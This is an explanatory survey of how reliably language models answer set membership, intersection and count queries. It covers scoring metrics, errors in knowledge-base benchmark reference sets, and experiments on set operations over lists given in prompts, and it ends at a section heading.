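# How reliably language models answer set intersection, membership and count queries

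## What is a set query, and when is an answer right?

A set query asks which things belong to a set, whether a particular thing belongs to it, or how many things it contains. People now put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. "Which countries border Italy?" is a set query. "What is the capital of Italy?" has a single answer, so a reply is either right or wrong. A reply to a set query is harder to grade because it can be partly right in more than one way.

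### One question in five forms

A film club owns six films. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Alien* and *Moon* are science-fiction films shot in England. *The Matrix* is a science-fiction film shot in Australia, *Labyrinth* is a fantasy film shot in England, and *Casablanca* is an American romance. S is the set of science-fiction films, and E is the set of films shot in England. The sets that a query combines, such as S and E, are called operand sets.

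| Form | Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is *Alien* a film shot in England? | *Alien* ∈ E | Yes |
| Intersection | List the science-fiction films shot in England. | S ∩ E | *2001*, *Alien*, *Moon* |
| Union | List the films that are science fiction, shot in England, or both. | S ∪ E | *2001*, *Alien*, *Moon*, *The Matrix*, *Labyrinth* |
| Difference | List the science-fiction films not shot in England. | S ∖ E | *The Matrix* |
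| Count | How many science-fiction films shot in England are there? | ∣S ∩ E∣ | 3 |

The sign ∈ means "is a member of", and the upright bars mean "the number of members of". People search in ordinary words that imply the set operation, as in "science-fiction films shot in England", an example from *QUEST*, a collection of such queries by Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023). A difference query, the form that contains the word "not", has a positive part as well as a negative one, according to *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (2025). The positive part keeps the question manageable, because "things not shot in England" on its own would include almost everything.

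The forms can also be combined. One query in QUEST is for epic films about Christianity not set in Israel, which is A ∩ B ∖ C. Malaviya and colleagues left out combinations whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the terms. In "science-fiction or horror films shot in England", the location may apply to both genres or only to horror, which gives different sets.

A set query also needs a rule for what belongs in the set, such as whether a film with a single London scene counts as "shot in England". AKBC (2026), a research workshop whose contest asks models for complete sets of facts, publishes a definition for each relation it tests. It defines "borders" as land borders, so Russia and Japan are not neighbours. Some sets cannot be defined this precisely. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives Albert Einstein's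 hobbies as an example. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate belongs on the list.

### Where the answer comes from

A knowledge base stores facts in a structured form that a program can query exactly. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is a large public one. Razniewski and colleagues define a knowledge base as a finite set of statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw. To retrieve a set, a program fixes some parts of the statement and leaves the others open. A query that fixes birthPlace and Warsaw but leaves the subject open returns everyone the knowledge base lists as born in Warsaw. For the film question, two such queries return S and E, and the program keeps the titles that appear in both.

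Instead of such a table, a language model has parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training leaves traces of facts in these parameters, so a model completing a sentence about Curie's birthplace can produce "Warsaw". *LM-KBC 2023* (Kalo, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in extracting structured facts from models this way, and *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) builds a graph of facts outward from one starting entity. But the model generates these facts as text, one prompt at a time, and nothing in its parameters works like the open slot in a database query, which returns every match and then stops. A generated list can also include false titles that read as smoothly as the true ones.

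That leaves four ways to answer a set query with a language model. The simplest is closed-book answering, in which the model relies only on its parameters. The AKBC rules, for instance, forbid web search and any lookup of facts. A second way is to give the model documents. A retriever, a search component, picks pages from a collection, and a model reads them and judges which entities qualify. The QUEST collection covers 325,505 entities, far too many to read for each question, so the model never considers a film whose page the retriever misses.

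The model can also write a database query or a program and have the computer perform the set operation. The usual query language is SPARQL for knowledge bases and SQL for ordinary tables. *MARS* (2026) describes a system that generates a SPARQL query and returns whatever the query finds. Finally, a search agent is a language model that repeatedly searches, reads and runs tools before it answers. It might find a list of films made at English studios, open each film's page to check the genre, and write a short script to remove duplicates.

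### Scoring a list

To grade a list, an evaluator needs a reference set, the list of members that a benchmark counts as the correct answer. Call the reference set G and the model's answer A. Then, in the notation that *CBench* (2021) uses for a single question, with its "recall" renamed completeness:

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

completeness = |A ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness)

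Precision is the share of items in the answer that belong to the reference set, and completeness is the share of items in the reference set that appear in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. Exact set match is stricter, scoring 1 if the answer and the reference set contain the same items and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we ask the model for the science-fiction films shot in England, and it returns *2001*, *Alien*, *The Matrix* and *Labyrinth*. The reference set has three films, and two of the four returned titles are right. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50. Completeness is 2/3, or 0.67, because *Moon* is missing. F1 is 0.57, and exact set match is 0.

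A model can score perfectly on either precision or completeness and still answer badly. If it returned only *Alien*, its precision would be 1.00 but its completeness would be 0.33. Returning the whole shelf would give a completeness of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the F1 of the answer above. The F1 is that high only because half the films on this small shelf belong to the set. With hundreds of thousands of entities, returning everything would make both precision and F1 almost zero.

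Papers use different names for these metrics. Many call completeness "recall", including those by Razniewski and colleagues, who use "completeness" only for the yes-or-no question of whether anything is missing. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), a set of queries about authors' books, calls exact set match "all correct", and *Knowledge Graph Question Answering via SPARQL Silhouette Generation* (2021) calls it "Answer Match".

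The F1 score also depends on how it is averaged. QUEST computes F1 for each question and averages the results, but some evaluators average precision and completeness first and then take their harmonic mean. For example, if one question has precision 1.0 and completeness 0.2, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.33, so QUEST's method gives 0.33. Under the other method, precision and completeness both average 0.6, so F1 is 0.6, nearly twice as high for the same answers.

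All of this assumes that a program can recognise a correct title when the model words it differently. Usbeck, Röder and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Question Answering Systems*, follow links between databases that mark two identifiers as the same entity. Abdin and colleagues compare the titles. They accept a match if one title contains the other or if the two are 80 percent similar by edit distance, a measure of how many characters differ. They chose a lenient rule so that a model would not lose a point for dropping a subtitle, but such a rule would also accept *Aliens* for *Alien*.

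### Empty sets and lucky counts

If the film club has no musicals, the right answer to a query for them is an empty list. AKBC has a real case: Mauritius has no land borders, so the set of countries it borders is empty. When the reference set is empty, the formula for completeness divides by zero, and if the model's answer is empty too, so does the formula for precision. Evaluators therefore have to choose a convention. Kalo and colleagues set completeness to 1 whenever the reference set is empty, and precision to 1 only if the model also returns nothing. F1 is then 1 for a correct "none" and 0 for anything else. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering via SPARQL Silhouette Generation* sets completeness to 0 when the model returns something, but arrives at the same F1. The rule is harsh, since one invented title lowers the score as much as twenty, but no answer can be partly right when the reference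 set is empty.

An empty answer causes more confusion when the correct set has members. Completeness is 0, so F1 is 0 too, but precision is undefined. Papers differ in how they describe one metric, Macro F1 QALD, which is named after a series of contests in answering questions from knowledge bases. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering via SPARQL Silhouette Generation* describes it as setting precision to 1 in such cases, while *MARS* describes it as counting only the questions that the system answered. Under the *MARS* description, a system could correctly answer one easy question in ten, leave the rest unanswered and still get a perfect score. An evaluator also has to distinguish the answer "there are none" from a failure to answer, such as "I don't know".

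Some benchmarks, such as QUEST, avoid the problem because every query's answer set has between 2 and 20 members. KITAB, by contrast, deliberately includes queries that no book satisfies, so a model can err by inventing one.

Counts have a different weakness, because a correct count can come from a wrong list. Suppose the model lists *2001*, *Alien* and *Labyrinth* as the club's science-fiction films shot in England and gives a count of three. The count is correct, but only because the list wrongly includes *Labyrinth* and omits one film that belongs. Even *The Matrix*, *Labyrinth* and *Casablanca*, all of them wrong, would give the right count. A matching count proves that a list is complete only if every item on it is correct. Razniewski and colleagues rely on this when they use known totals to check whether a knowledge base has gaps, and they explicitly assume that the facts already in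 it are true. A language model's list may contain false items, so an evaluator has to ask for the films to know whether a correct count is based on the right ones.

### What the records leave out

Suppose the club's catalogue gives no shooting location for *Moon*. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the records is false, so *Moon* was not shot in England. Under the open-world assumption, the blank means only that nobody entered the fact, so the location is unknown. Razniewski and colleagues ask whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen. If a knowledge base has no statement that she was, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown".

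With an ordinary "which" question, the blank shortens the list of science-fiction films shot in England from three to two. If the question asks which were *not* shot in England, a closed-world reading wrongly adds *Moon* to *The Matrix*. A strict open-world reading avoids this error but is too cautious, and returns an empty list because no film is certain to qualify. The catalogue records only where each film was shot, never where it was not, so even *The Matrix*, with Australia on file, might have an English location that nobody entered.

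Counting has the same problem. A closed-world reading treats the count of two as the true total. If entries may be missing, as an open-world reading allows, we can conclude only that the total is at least two, and only if the existing entries are correct.

Neither assumption suits every case. We can reasonably assume that anyone missing from a company's payroll database is not an employee, but we cannot assume that a fact missing from a knowledge base built from the web is false. Razniewski and colleagues describe a compromise, the partial completeness assumption. If a knowledge base has at least one value for an entity's property, we assume it has all of them, and if it has none, we assume nothing. Under this assumption, *The Matrix* counts as not shot in England, while whether *Moon* was shot there remains unknown.

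These choices come from the records a benchmark uses. In the AKBC data, the answer to "In which city did this person die?" is empty if the person is alive or if no city is known. A reference set can therefore be faulty because it omits a true city, and a model that gave that city would be marked wrong.

### Two routes to the same wrong list

There are at least two ways a model could have arrived at the earlier answer of *2001*, *Alien*, *The Matrix* and *Labyrinth*, which scored 0.57.

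In one, the model has wrong or missing facts. It places *The Matrix* at an English studio, classes *Labyrinth* as science fiction and has no location for *Moon*. It then correctly keeps exactly the films that satisfy both conditions according to these facts, and gets those four titles. These are recall errors, meaning that the model did not obtain a fact or member it needed, or obtained it wrongly, whether from memory, retrieval or search.

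In the other case, the model would give the right genre and location if asked about each film separately. But when it puts the list together, it includes *The Matrix* for its genre and *Labyrinth* for its location, as if the question had said "or" instead of "and", and it leaves out *Moon*. These are set-reasoning errors, in which the model has the facts it needs but filters, combines or counts them wrongly.

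This distinction also applies to the other ways of answering. If a database has no location for *Moon*, the result is a recall error. If the model writes a query for the union of S and E instead of the required intersection, that is a set-reasoning error, however good the database is. Better sources can fix recall errors, but a model that reads "and" as "or" needs better reasoning. The list and its scores don't show which error occurred, so an evaluator needs a further test, such as giving the model all the facts in the prompt and asking again.

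## What do the knowledge-base benchmarks test, and are their answers correct?

Precision, completeness and F1 compare an answer with a reference set, so they can be no more reliable than that set. Many benchmarks get their reference sets from a knowledge base. A researcher pairs an English question with a database query, and the query's results count as the correct answer. This is much faster than looking up every member by hand, but it copies the knowledge base's gaps and outdated entries into the reference set.

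Most of these benchmarks use Wikidata, DBpedia or Freebase, which are public knowledge bases. DBpedia takes most of its facts from the information boxes in Wikipedia articles. Freebase closed in 2016, so a benchmark built on it describes the world as of about 2015.

### Five benchmarks

WebQSP is based on WebQuestions, a collection of questions from Google's search suggestions, such as "who voiced meg on family guy?" Crowd workers had looked up the original answers. For *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) instead asked five annotators who knew Freebase well to write SPARQL queries. In a sample of 50 questions, the crowd workers' answers were completely right for 66 percent, and for only 6 of the 14 questions with several answers. An expert who wrote queries got 94 percent right and took 21 seconds per question,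 while collecting answers by hand took 82 seconds. Typing out a long list of answers takes time, but the query that produces it may be no longer than a query for a single fact.

ComplexWebQuestions, from *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018), adds conditions to WebQSP's queries. For GrailQA, from *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020), a program generated queries over Freebase, and graduate students and crowd workers put them into English. *LC-QuAD 2.0* (Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues) covers both Wikidata and DBpedia. QALD (Question Answering over Linked Data) is a series of contests with hand-written questions. Its tenth round (QALD, 2022) moved from DBpedia to Wikidata.

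| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Conjunctions and counts | Knowledge base | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Search suggestions; experts wrote the queries | Mostly simple questions, some with extra filters | Freebase | F1, exact set match, Hits@1 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Program extended WebQSP queries; crowd workers reworded them | 45% conjunctions; no count type | Freebase | Hits@1 |
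| GrailQA | Program generated queries; students and crowd workers worded them | 5% counts; 31% use two or more relations | Freebase | Match of the query itself, F1 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Program filled query templates; crowd workers reworded them | Includes yes-or-no and multi-relation questions | Wikidata, DBpedia | F1 |
| QALD | Annotators wrote questions and queries by hand | Mixed types | DBpedia, later Wikidata | Macro F1 QALD |

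Few of these questions have many answers. In ComplexWebQuestions, 70 percent have a single answer, and the average is 2.3 reference answers. In GrailQA, 68 percent have a single answer. When a question has two conditions and one answer, a system can solve it by finding one item that meets both, without completing a set. QUEST is harder in this respect because every query has at least two answers.

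Answers to the count questions can be much larger. One GrailQA question asks how many Netflix titles share a genre with *The Big Hustle*, and the reference answer is 20,104. That is too many titles to check by hand, so the only basis for the number is what Freebase contained.

### From a query to a reference set

Talmor and Berant illustrate their method with a WebQSP question, "What movies have Robert Pattinson starred in?" Its query, somewhat simplified, asks Freebase for every x that fits this pattern:

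Robert Pattinson → acted in → x

A program then looks in Freebase for a second condition that some of these films meet and others don't. It finds a producer, Erwin Stoff, and adds a line:

x → produced by → Erwin Stoff

Each line alone returns a set of films. Because x stands for the same film in both lines, the two together return the intersection of those sets. The program keeps the new query only if its result is smaller than the original set and contains at least one film.

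The program then puts the query into English using 687 templates that Talmor and Berant wrote to turn Freebase relations into phrases. In this example, it appends "and that was produced by Erwin Stoff" to the original question. A crowd worker rewrites the clumsy result as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?", and one or two others check the rewording. Running the query on Freebase gives the reference set.

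Nobody in this process checks the films against a source outside Freebase. The rewording also changed "movies" to "film", so the question now suggests a single answer even if the query returns several films. Another question, "What building in Vienna, Austria has 50 floors?", began as a tourist's question about what to do and see in Vienna, and the program added the condition about floors.

In GrailQA, a graduate student also reviews each generated query and rejects any that no real person would ask, which removed 13.5 percent of them. After the crowd workers reword a question, the program swaps in other entities, so one wording yields several questions with different reference sets.

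### Why one hit does not measure a set

Talmor and Berant graded only the top-ranked answer and counted it as correct if it matched any member of the reference set. Later papers usually call this score Hits@1. For the film club's science-fiction films shot in England, the single answer *Alien* gets full marks, although its completeness is 0.33.

In practice, scoring can be even more lenient. In *Delegate or Pay*, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) tested an agent that explores Freebase step by step and scored its answers with the matching rule from an earlier system, Think-on-Graph. The rule ignores capitalization and spaces, and accepts any answer that equals a reference name, contains one, or is contained in one. A list passes if at least one of its names is right, so a model that returned the club's whole shelf would also get full marks. The answer *Moonraker* would also pass, because it contains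 *Moon*. The original code accepted an empty answer too, but Terrenzi and Ayvaz changed that.

Hits@1 can also mark correct answers wrong when the reference set lists only one of many valid answers. This happens in SimpleQuestions, an older Freebase benchmark in which each question comes from a single fact. An annotator might start from one film and write "name a film directed by X". Any other film by X then counts as wrong.

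Terrenzi and Ayvaz measured the effect on 1,000 of these questions. They checked whether each of their agent's answers matched the annotated name, and whether it was valid, meaning that Freebase lists it for the same entity and relation. When the agent's search produced at most five candidates, 90.0 percent of the answers matched and 90.3 percent were valid. With 6 to 100 candidates, 64.2 percent matched and 81.3 percent were valid. With more than 100, only 9.0 percent matched, but 80.8 percent were valid. Over the whole sample, the agent missed the annotated name 261 times, and in 168 of those cases (64 percent) its answer was valid.

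On the largest sets, then, Hits@1 mainly measures whether the agent guessed which film the annotator had in mind. The more generous score fixes that problem but still depends only on the first item, so a system that can name one film by a director scores the same as one that can list them all. The agent returned a list for 37 percent of the questions, and neither score penalized missing members.

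### How many reference answers are wrong

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets. Two reviewers with experience in the field examined each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged 57 percent of the pairs correct. The share was 52 percent for WebQSP, 49 percent for ComplexWebQuestions, 30 percent for GrailQA and 38 percent for the two versions of LC-QuAD combined. It was higher for the hand-written QALD questions, at 62 percent for QALD-9 and 63 percent for QALD-9-Plus. The audit did not include QALD-10.

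Most of these samples had only 60 items, so the true rates could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. The ComplexWebQuestions estimate used 300 items and could be off by about 6 points. The rates also reflect more than false answers, because the reviewers marked down ambiguous and unanswerable questions, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" from WebQSP.

The benchmarks' creators had reported far fewer errors than Zhang and colleagues found. Yih and colleagues found 94 percent of their query-based answers correct, and Gu and colleagues put GrailQA's error rate at 5.6 percent. The earlier and later figures can both be right. Gu and colleagues checked whether the English question meant the same as the query, while Zhang and colleagues checked whether the answer was true. A query can match its question and still return a wrong answer if the data is faulty. Some WebQSP answers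 may also have gone out of date in the nine years between its two checks.

Terrenzi and Ayvaz approached the problem from the other side, by taking 50 random questions from ComplexWebQuestions that their agent had supposedly got wrong and reading through its work. They found these causes:

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty reference answer or question, or the agent's answer was also correct | 26 |
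| Failed tool calls, loops or an exhausted budget | 8 |
| Wrong relation, or no path to the answer | 6 |
| Search stopped too early, or skipped a condition | 6 |
| Wrong decision when filtering or selecting | 2 |
| Request timed out | 2 |

About half of the apparent errors were not mistakes by the agent. For Charlie Hunnam's most recent film, for example, the reference answer is *Pacific Rim*, but the agent gave *Crimson Peak*, which came out later. Some of the real errors arose because the agent tried to intersect two lists but had no tool for doing so.

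Terrenzi and Ayvaz inspected only answers marked wrong. Some of the answers marked right presumably matched a faulty reference, so counting half of the agent's misses as correct would not be enough to correct its score.

Errors in the benchmarks were apparent early on. Talmor and Berant tried to answer 100 of their own questions using Google, spending up to four minutes on each, and scored 63 percent. Of their misses, 27 percent were correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, 11.5 percent were on questions with no correct reference answer, and another 11.5 percent were on questions that a crowd worker had garbled.

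### Missing, stale and ambiguous facts

The simplest fault is a reference set that omits a correct member. A question in one of the audited datasets asks which animals support the British coat of arms, and its reference set contains only the lion. A model that answers "lion and unicorn" is right, but it scores 0.5 on precision and 0 on exact set match. Another question asks for a fossil from the Eocene, which lasted more than 20 million years, and accepts only one species.

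Yih and colleagues acknowledged that Freebase could have gaps and errors, and told their annotators to write the query that would give the right answer if it were complete and correct. A correct query can therefore return an incomplete or incorrect reference set. They also marked 18.5 percent of the original WebQuestions as unanswerable, partly because of problems with the questions and partly because Freebase was not a suitable source for the answers. This removed questions that gaps in Freebase left with no answer, but it could not detect partial answers, such as a query that returned nine of a set's ten members.

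Missing facts affect counts more than lists. If Freebase lacks one title, a list of 20,000 is still almost perfect, but the count is wrong, and a model that gives the true number gets no credit.

Outdated answer lists include members that no longer belong and leave out new ones. In WebQSP, the listed answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A list of release dates for films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby* stops before his 2023 film. On questions about the present, a model will lose marks for giving newer facts than the benchmark contains.

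Ambiguous conditions are harder to repair, because more than one reference set can be defensible. In WebQSP, the reference list for "the book written by Charles Darwin" has 153 entries, of which only 94 are distinct. Wang, Jedema and colleagues (2026) give a subtler case in *Graph Query Generation with Constraint-guided Large Language Agents*. A query for drugs used to treat tetany, a condition that causes muscle spasms, returns calcium among its results. The question does not mention approval, but if the person wanted only approved drugs, the query needs a further condition, which excludes calcium.

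These faults can affect each condition of an intersection. A film enters the reference set only if both its genre and its location are recorded, so one missing record excludes it. Suppose the film club's catalogue has no location for *Moon* and no genre for *Alien*. The set of science-fiction films then lacks *Alien*, and the set of films shot in England lacks *Moon*. Each set is 75 percent complete, with three of its four members. Their intersection should contain three films but contains only *2001*, so it is 33 percent complete.

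A model that correctly named all three films would then have a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50, while one that repeated the catalogue's mistake would score 1 on both.

We can put bounds on the damage. Take only the true members of S ∩ E, and let a be the share whose membership in S is on record, and b the share whose membership in E is on record. The completeness of the recorded intersection then lies between these values:

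lowest: a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

highest: the smaller of a and b

If both shares are 90 percent, the intersection is between 80 and 90 percent complete. It reaches 90 only if the same films lack both facts. If the gaps are unrelated, the result is a × b, or 81 percent, and a third condition that is also 90 percent complete lowers it to 73 percent. Obscure films probably tend to lack several facts at once, so the real loss may be smaller than the product suggests, though never smaller than the loss from the least complete condition alone.

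False entries differ from missing ones because an intersection can remove them. Talmor and Berant ask which city hosted Euro 2012 matches and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. A search for the author finds both Ken Follett, born in Cardiff, and Adam Zagajewski, born in Lviv. Cardiff hosted no matches, so the intersection contains only Lviv, the correct answer. If Lviv had been missing from either set, there would have been no answer. An intersection can therefore have good precision and still be badly incomplete.

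Questions with more conditions are also more likely to have outdated or ambiguous answers. One ComplexWebQuestions item asks which countries bordering Mexico have an army of fewer than 1,050 people. Borders seldom move, but the size of an army changes from year to year, and the reference set is out of date as soon as either fact is. If two conditions can each be read in two ways, there are up to four possible reference sets, and the benchmark contains only one.

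### What newer scores can show

Scores on these benchmarks are now high. According to Terrenzi and Ayvaz, the best results come from SoG-R1, which trains a fairly small language model on each benchmark's training questions. It reaches a Hits@1 of 91.7 percent on WebQSP and 88.7 percent on ComplexWebQuestions. Their own agent, which needs no such training, reaches 89.7 and 81.6 percent.

If only 49 percent of the ComplexWebQuestions items are sound, as the audit found, a system that scores 88.7 percent must have matched the reference answer on faulty items that make up at least 39 percent of all questions. Some of those matches are still correct, because the reference set may contain one of several correct answers and the system can name that one. In other cases the system has probably repeated the error, because it uses the same old copy of Freebase that produced the reference answers, which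 still lists Humala as in office. Training on questions from the same benchmark may also teach a model the annotators' habits.

A high score therefore shows that a system can get from the entity in the question to a relevant fact in Freebase. Terrenzi and Ayvaz give the agent the starting entity, and the systems they compare get the same help. The score does not show how often the answer is true today. It is also unfair to compare such a system with a closed-book model, which was not given the copy of Freebase and whose answers may reflect later events.

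Comparisons between similar systems are more informative. Terrenzi and Ayvaz ran three agents with the same language model, the same copy of Freebase and the same questions. On the conjunctions in ComplexWebQuestions, Think-on-Graph scored 56.1 percent, Search-on-Graph 81.1 percent, and their own agent 82.1 percent. Faulty reference answers affected all three scores and are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, but they could explain a gap of one point. The scores are Hits@1, which doesn't measure how many members of the intersection the agents found.

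F1 does take the whole set into account. Wang and colleagues, for instance, report F1 gains of 4.9 percent on GrailQA for a system that writes database queries. But F1 uses the same reference sets, so a higher score means closer agreement with Freebase, including where Freebase has gaps.

Usbeck, Yan and colleagues wrote in *QALD-10* that benchmarks that depend on Freebase and DBpedia were gradually falling out of use, but Zhang and colleagues counted about 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that still relied on WebQSP or ComplexWebQuestions.

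Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, from recent Wikidata. A language model writes a question, an answer and a query, and a program runs the query. If the result differs from the answer, another model tries up to three times to repair the query, and the program discards the question if every attempt fails. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 remained. The reviewers found 96 percent of a sample of 300 correct. This procedure catches mistakes in the query but not gaps in Wikidata.

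Scores on the new benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, also depend on how strictly answers are matched. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored 47 percent when its answers had to match the reference text exactly, and 57 percent when a second language model could accept different wordings. Like its predecessors, KGQAGen-10k is of limited use for testing set queries, because 84.5 percent of its questions have only one answer.

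## Can models do set operations on lists they are shown?

An evaluator can avoid the faulty reference sets of the knowledge-base benchmarks by putting the lists in the prompt. If the prompt lists science-fiction films and films shot in England, a short program can find the titles on both lists. The model needs no knowledge of cinema to do the same, so its mistakes are errors in set reasoning.

### Membership in a set of four

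The simplest test of this kind is to show a model four items and ask whether a particular item is among them. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models and 22 sets in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*. Ten sets were complete categories, such as the card suits or the compass directions. Six contained related words or numbers, such as four fruits, and the other six contained unrelated items, such as candy, amethyst, belt and pond.

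They asked about each member of the full set, where the right answer is yes. They also removed one member and asked about it, where the right answer is no. For the complete and related sets, they asked about an intruder from another set too, such as "East" among the card suits. The order of a list should not affect the answer, so they tested every order, which is 24 for four items and 6 for the three items left after a removal. That gives:

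16 complete or related sets × (24 × 4 + 6 × 4 + 6 × 4) = 2,304 questions

6 unrelated sets × (24 × 4 + 6 × 4) = 720 questions

Each of these 3,024 questions appeared in 960 English wordings and as 1,920 snippets of Python code whose result the model had to predict, so each model answered 8,709,120 prompts.

| Model | Correct answers | Accepted the removed member | Accepted an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
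| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.67% | 5.72% | 4.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 1.54% | 0.59% |
| Mistral-24B | 98.51% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.89% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.83% | 0.59% | 0.19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.47% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.46% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

All seven are open-weight models from 2024 or early 2025. The prompts told them to answer in one word, so they could not go through the list in writing first. The models scored high but still gave roughly 800,000 wrong answers.

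Two models with similar accuracy can fail in opposite ways. Mistral-24B almost never accepted an absent item, so nearly all its errors involved items that were on the list. It failed to confirm about 2 percent of those. About two-thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's errors were false acceptances. If we used these models to filter a list, Mistral's errors would mostly be dropping items that belong, and Llama's would mostly be keeping items that don't.

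The errors also depended on the order in which a set was listed, which should make no difference. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly that the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain "East", but got the question wrong when Hergert and colleagues listed the same suits as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). They always took the model's most likely next word, so the change was not due to chance. A few percent of the questions failed in at least one order. This is higher than the overall error rate, as expected, because a single wrong answer across 24 orders is enough for a question to count.

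Wording had a similar effect. Every model made at least one error on questions of the form "Does the set [North, South, West, East] include the string North?" All seven models were perfect with one wording that listed the set's members in one sentence and asked about the item in the next. But there was no general rule for writing a good prompt. Some models did better when the set came first and others when the item came first, and none of the 480 one-sentence wordings worked perfectly for all seven.

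The meaning of the words also affected the answers. Five of the seven models, all but the two 70B Llama models, were more likely to wrongly accept a removed member, such as Diamonds when the list held the other three suits, than an intruder such as East. Hergert and colleagues call this semantic leakage, meaning that a word's connection to the others makes a false "yes" more likely. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the removed members include those of the unrelated sets and the intruders do not. Related meanings could also help, since every model made fewer errors on related words than on unrelated ones with the one-sentence English wordings.

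### Combining two lists

To intersect two lists, a model has to check every item on one list against the other, so small error rates add up. If each check is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the model will get every check right for 85 percent of 16-item lists, but only 37 percent of 100-item lists.

*SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) measured how accuracy fell as sets grew in seven models of that period, including GPT-3.5, Claude models of Claude 3 Sonnet's generation and Llama 3 70B. Each prompt gave two sets of equal size, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 members each, and asked for their union, intersection, difference or symmetric difference (the items in exactly one of the two sets). The members were numbers or English words, which in some prompts had a fixed length of one to four characters. Some prompts asked for the answer alone and others for step-by-step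 work. Partly correct answers earned no credit.

| Operation | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Intersection | 57.9% | 82.9% |
| Difference | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| Symmetric difference | 62.0% | 68.1% |

Average accuracy across the operations fell from 90 percent for sets of two to 81 percent for four, 70 percent for eight and 54 percent for sixteen. Union was the easiest operation, probably because a model can produce a mostly correct answer by copying out both lists.

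Akhbari and colleagues drew the set members at random, and two random sets of four-digit numbers seldom overlap, so many of the correct intersections were probably empty, which may explain the low score for intersections of numbers. If they were empty, the test mainly measured whether a model would invent a shared member. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent on one-digit numbers to 73.2 percent on four-digit ones, but it is hard to tell whether length itself caused the drop, because sets of longer numbers are also less likely to overlap.

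The sharpest failure came from an experiment with related words, which Akhbari and colleagues ran only on Claude Haiku. They filled one set with words from one category, such as mammals, and the other with words from a second category, such as vehicles. Then they swapped half the words between the sets, so that each contained both categories. One swapped pair was:

{appearing, nan, grandpa, turnout}

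{presence, gramps, appearance, granny}

The two sets have no words in common, so their intersection is empty, although "grandpa" and "gramps" mean the same thing, as do "nan" and "granny". Haiku got 91 percent of the intersections right before the swap and 50 percent after it, compared with 87 percent for words drawn at random.

The most likely explanation is that the model matched words by meaning when it should have matched them exactly. The results on the other operations support this. When two sets share no members, their union and symmetric difference are the same set. Yet after the swap, Haiku got 89 percent of the unions right and only 66 percent of the symmetric differences, as if it had removed words that it wrongly treated as shared.

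This matters for real set queries because they usually combine sets of similar things. A list of science-fiction films and a list of films shot in England both contain film titles, and some titles, such as *Alien* and *Aliens*, are close in spelling and meaning.

### Judging items one by one, or listing them all

A model that can check single items well may still produce a bad list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two tasks in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They showed a model a list of whole numbers and a condition: even, divisible by 3, greater than 50, or prime. In one version, the model wrote out every number that met the condition. In the other, it answered yes or no for each number separately. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, on 240 such lists, without letting the models reason first.

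| Model | F1 when listing | F1 when judging each number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The 7B model correctly judged whether a number was even or prime in practically every case, so keeping the numbers it approved would have given a nearly perfect list. When it wrote the list itself, F1 was only 0.70. To write a list in one go, a model also has to choose the next item and when to stop, without recording a judgment on the items it skips.

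Chen and colleagues repeated the test on lists of 15 English words, with conditions such as "contains a double letter". The scores were lower, but the 72B model still did better when judging (0.77) than when listing (0.48). Two Llama models also did better at judging, by 0.13 and 0.19.

Part of the gap comes from the output format. About 42 percent of what the smallest Qwen model wrote was not on the list it was given, and having models fill in a checkbox for every item raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the model. The models probably understood the condition, because the short programs they wrote to express it had an F1 of about 0.99.

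Across their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the main error was leaving members out. Missing items are harder to notice than wrong ones, which are visible in the result, because the reader has to go back through the original items to find them.

### Splitting a long intersection

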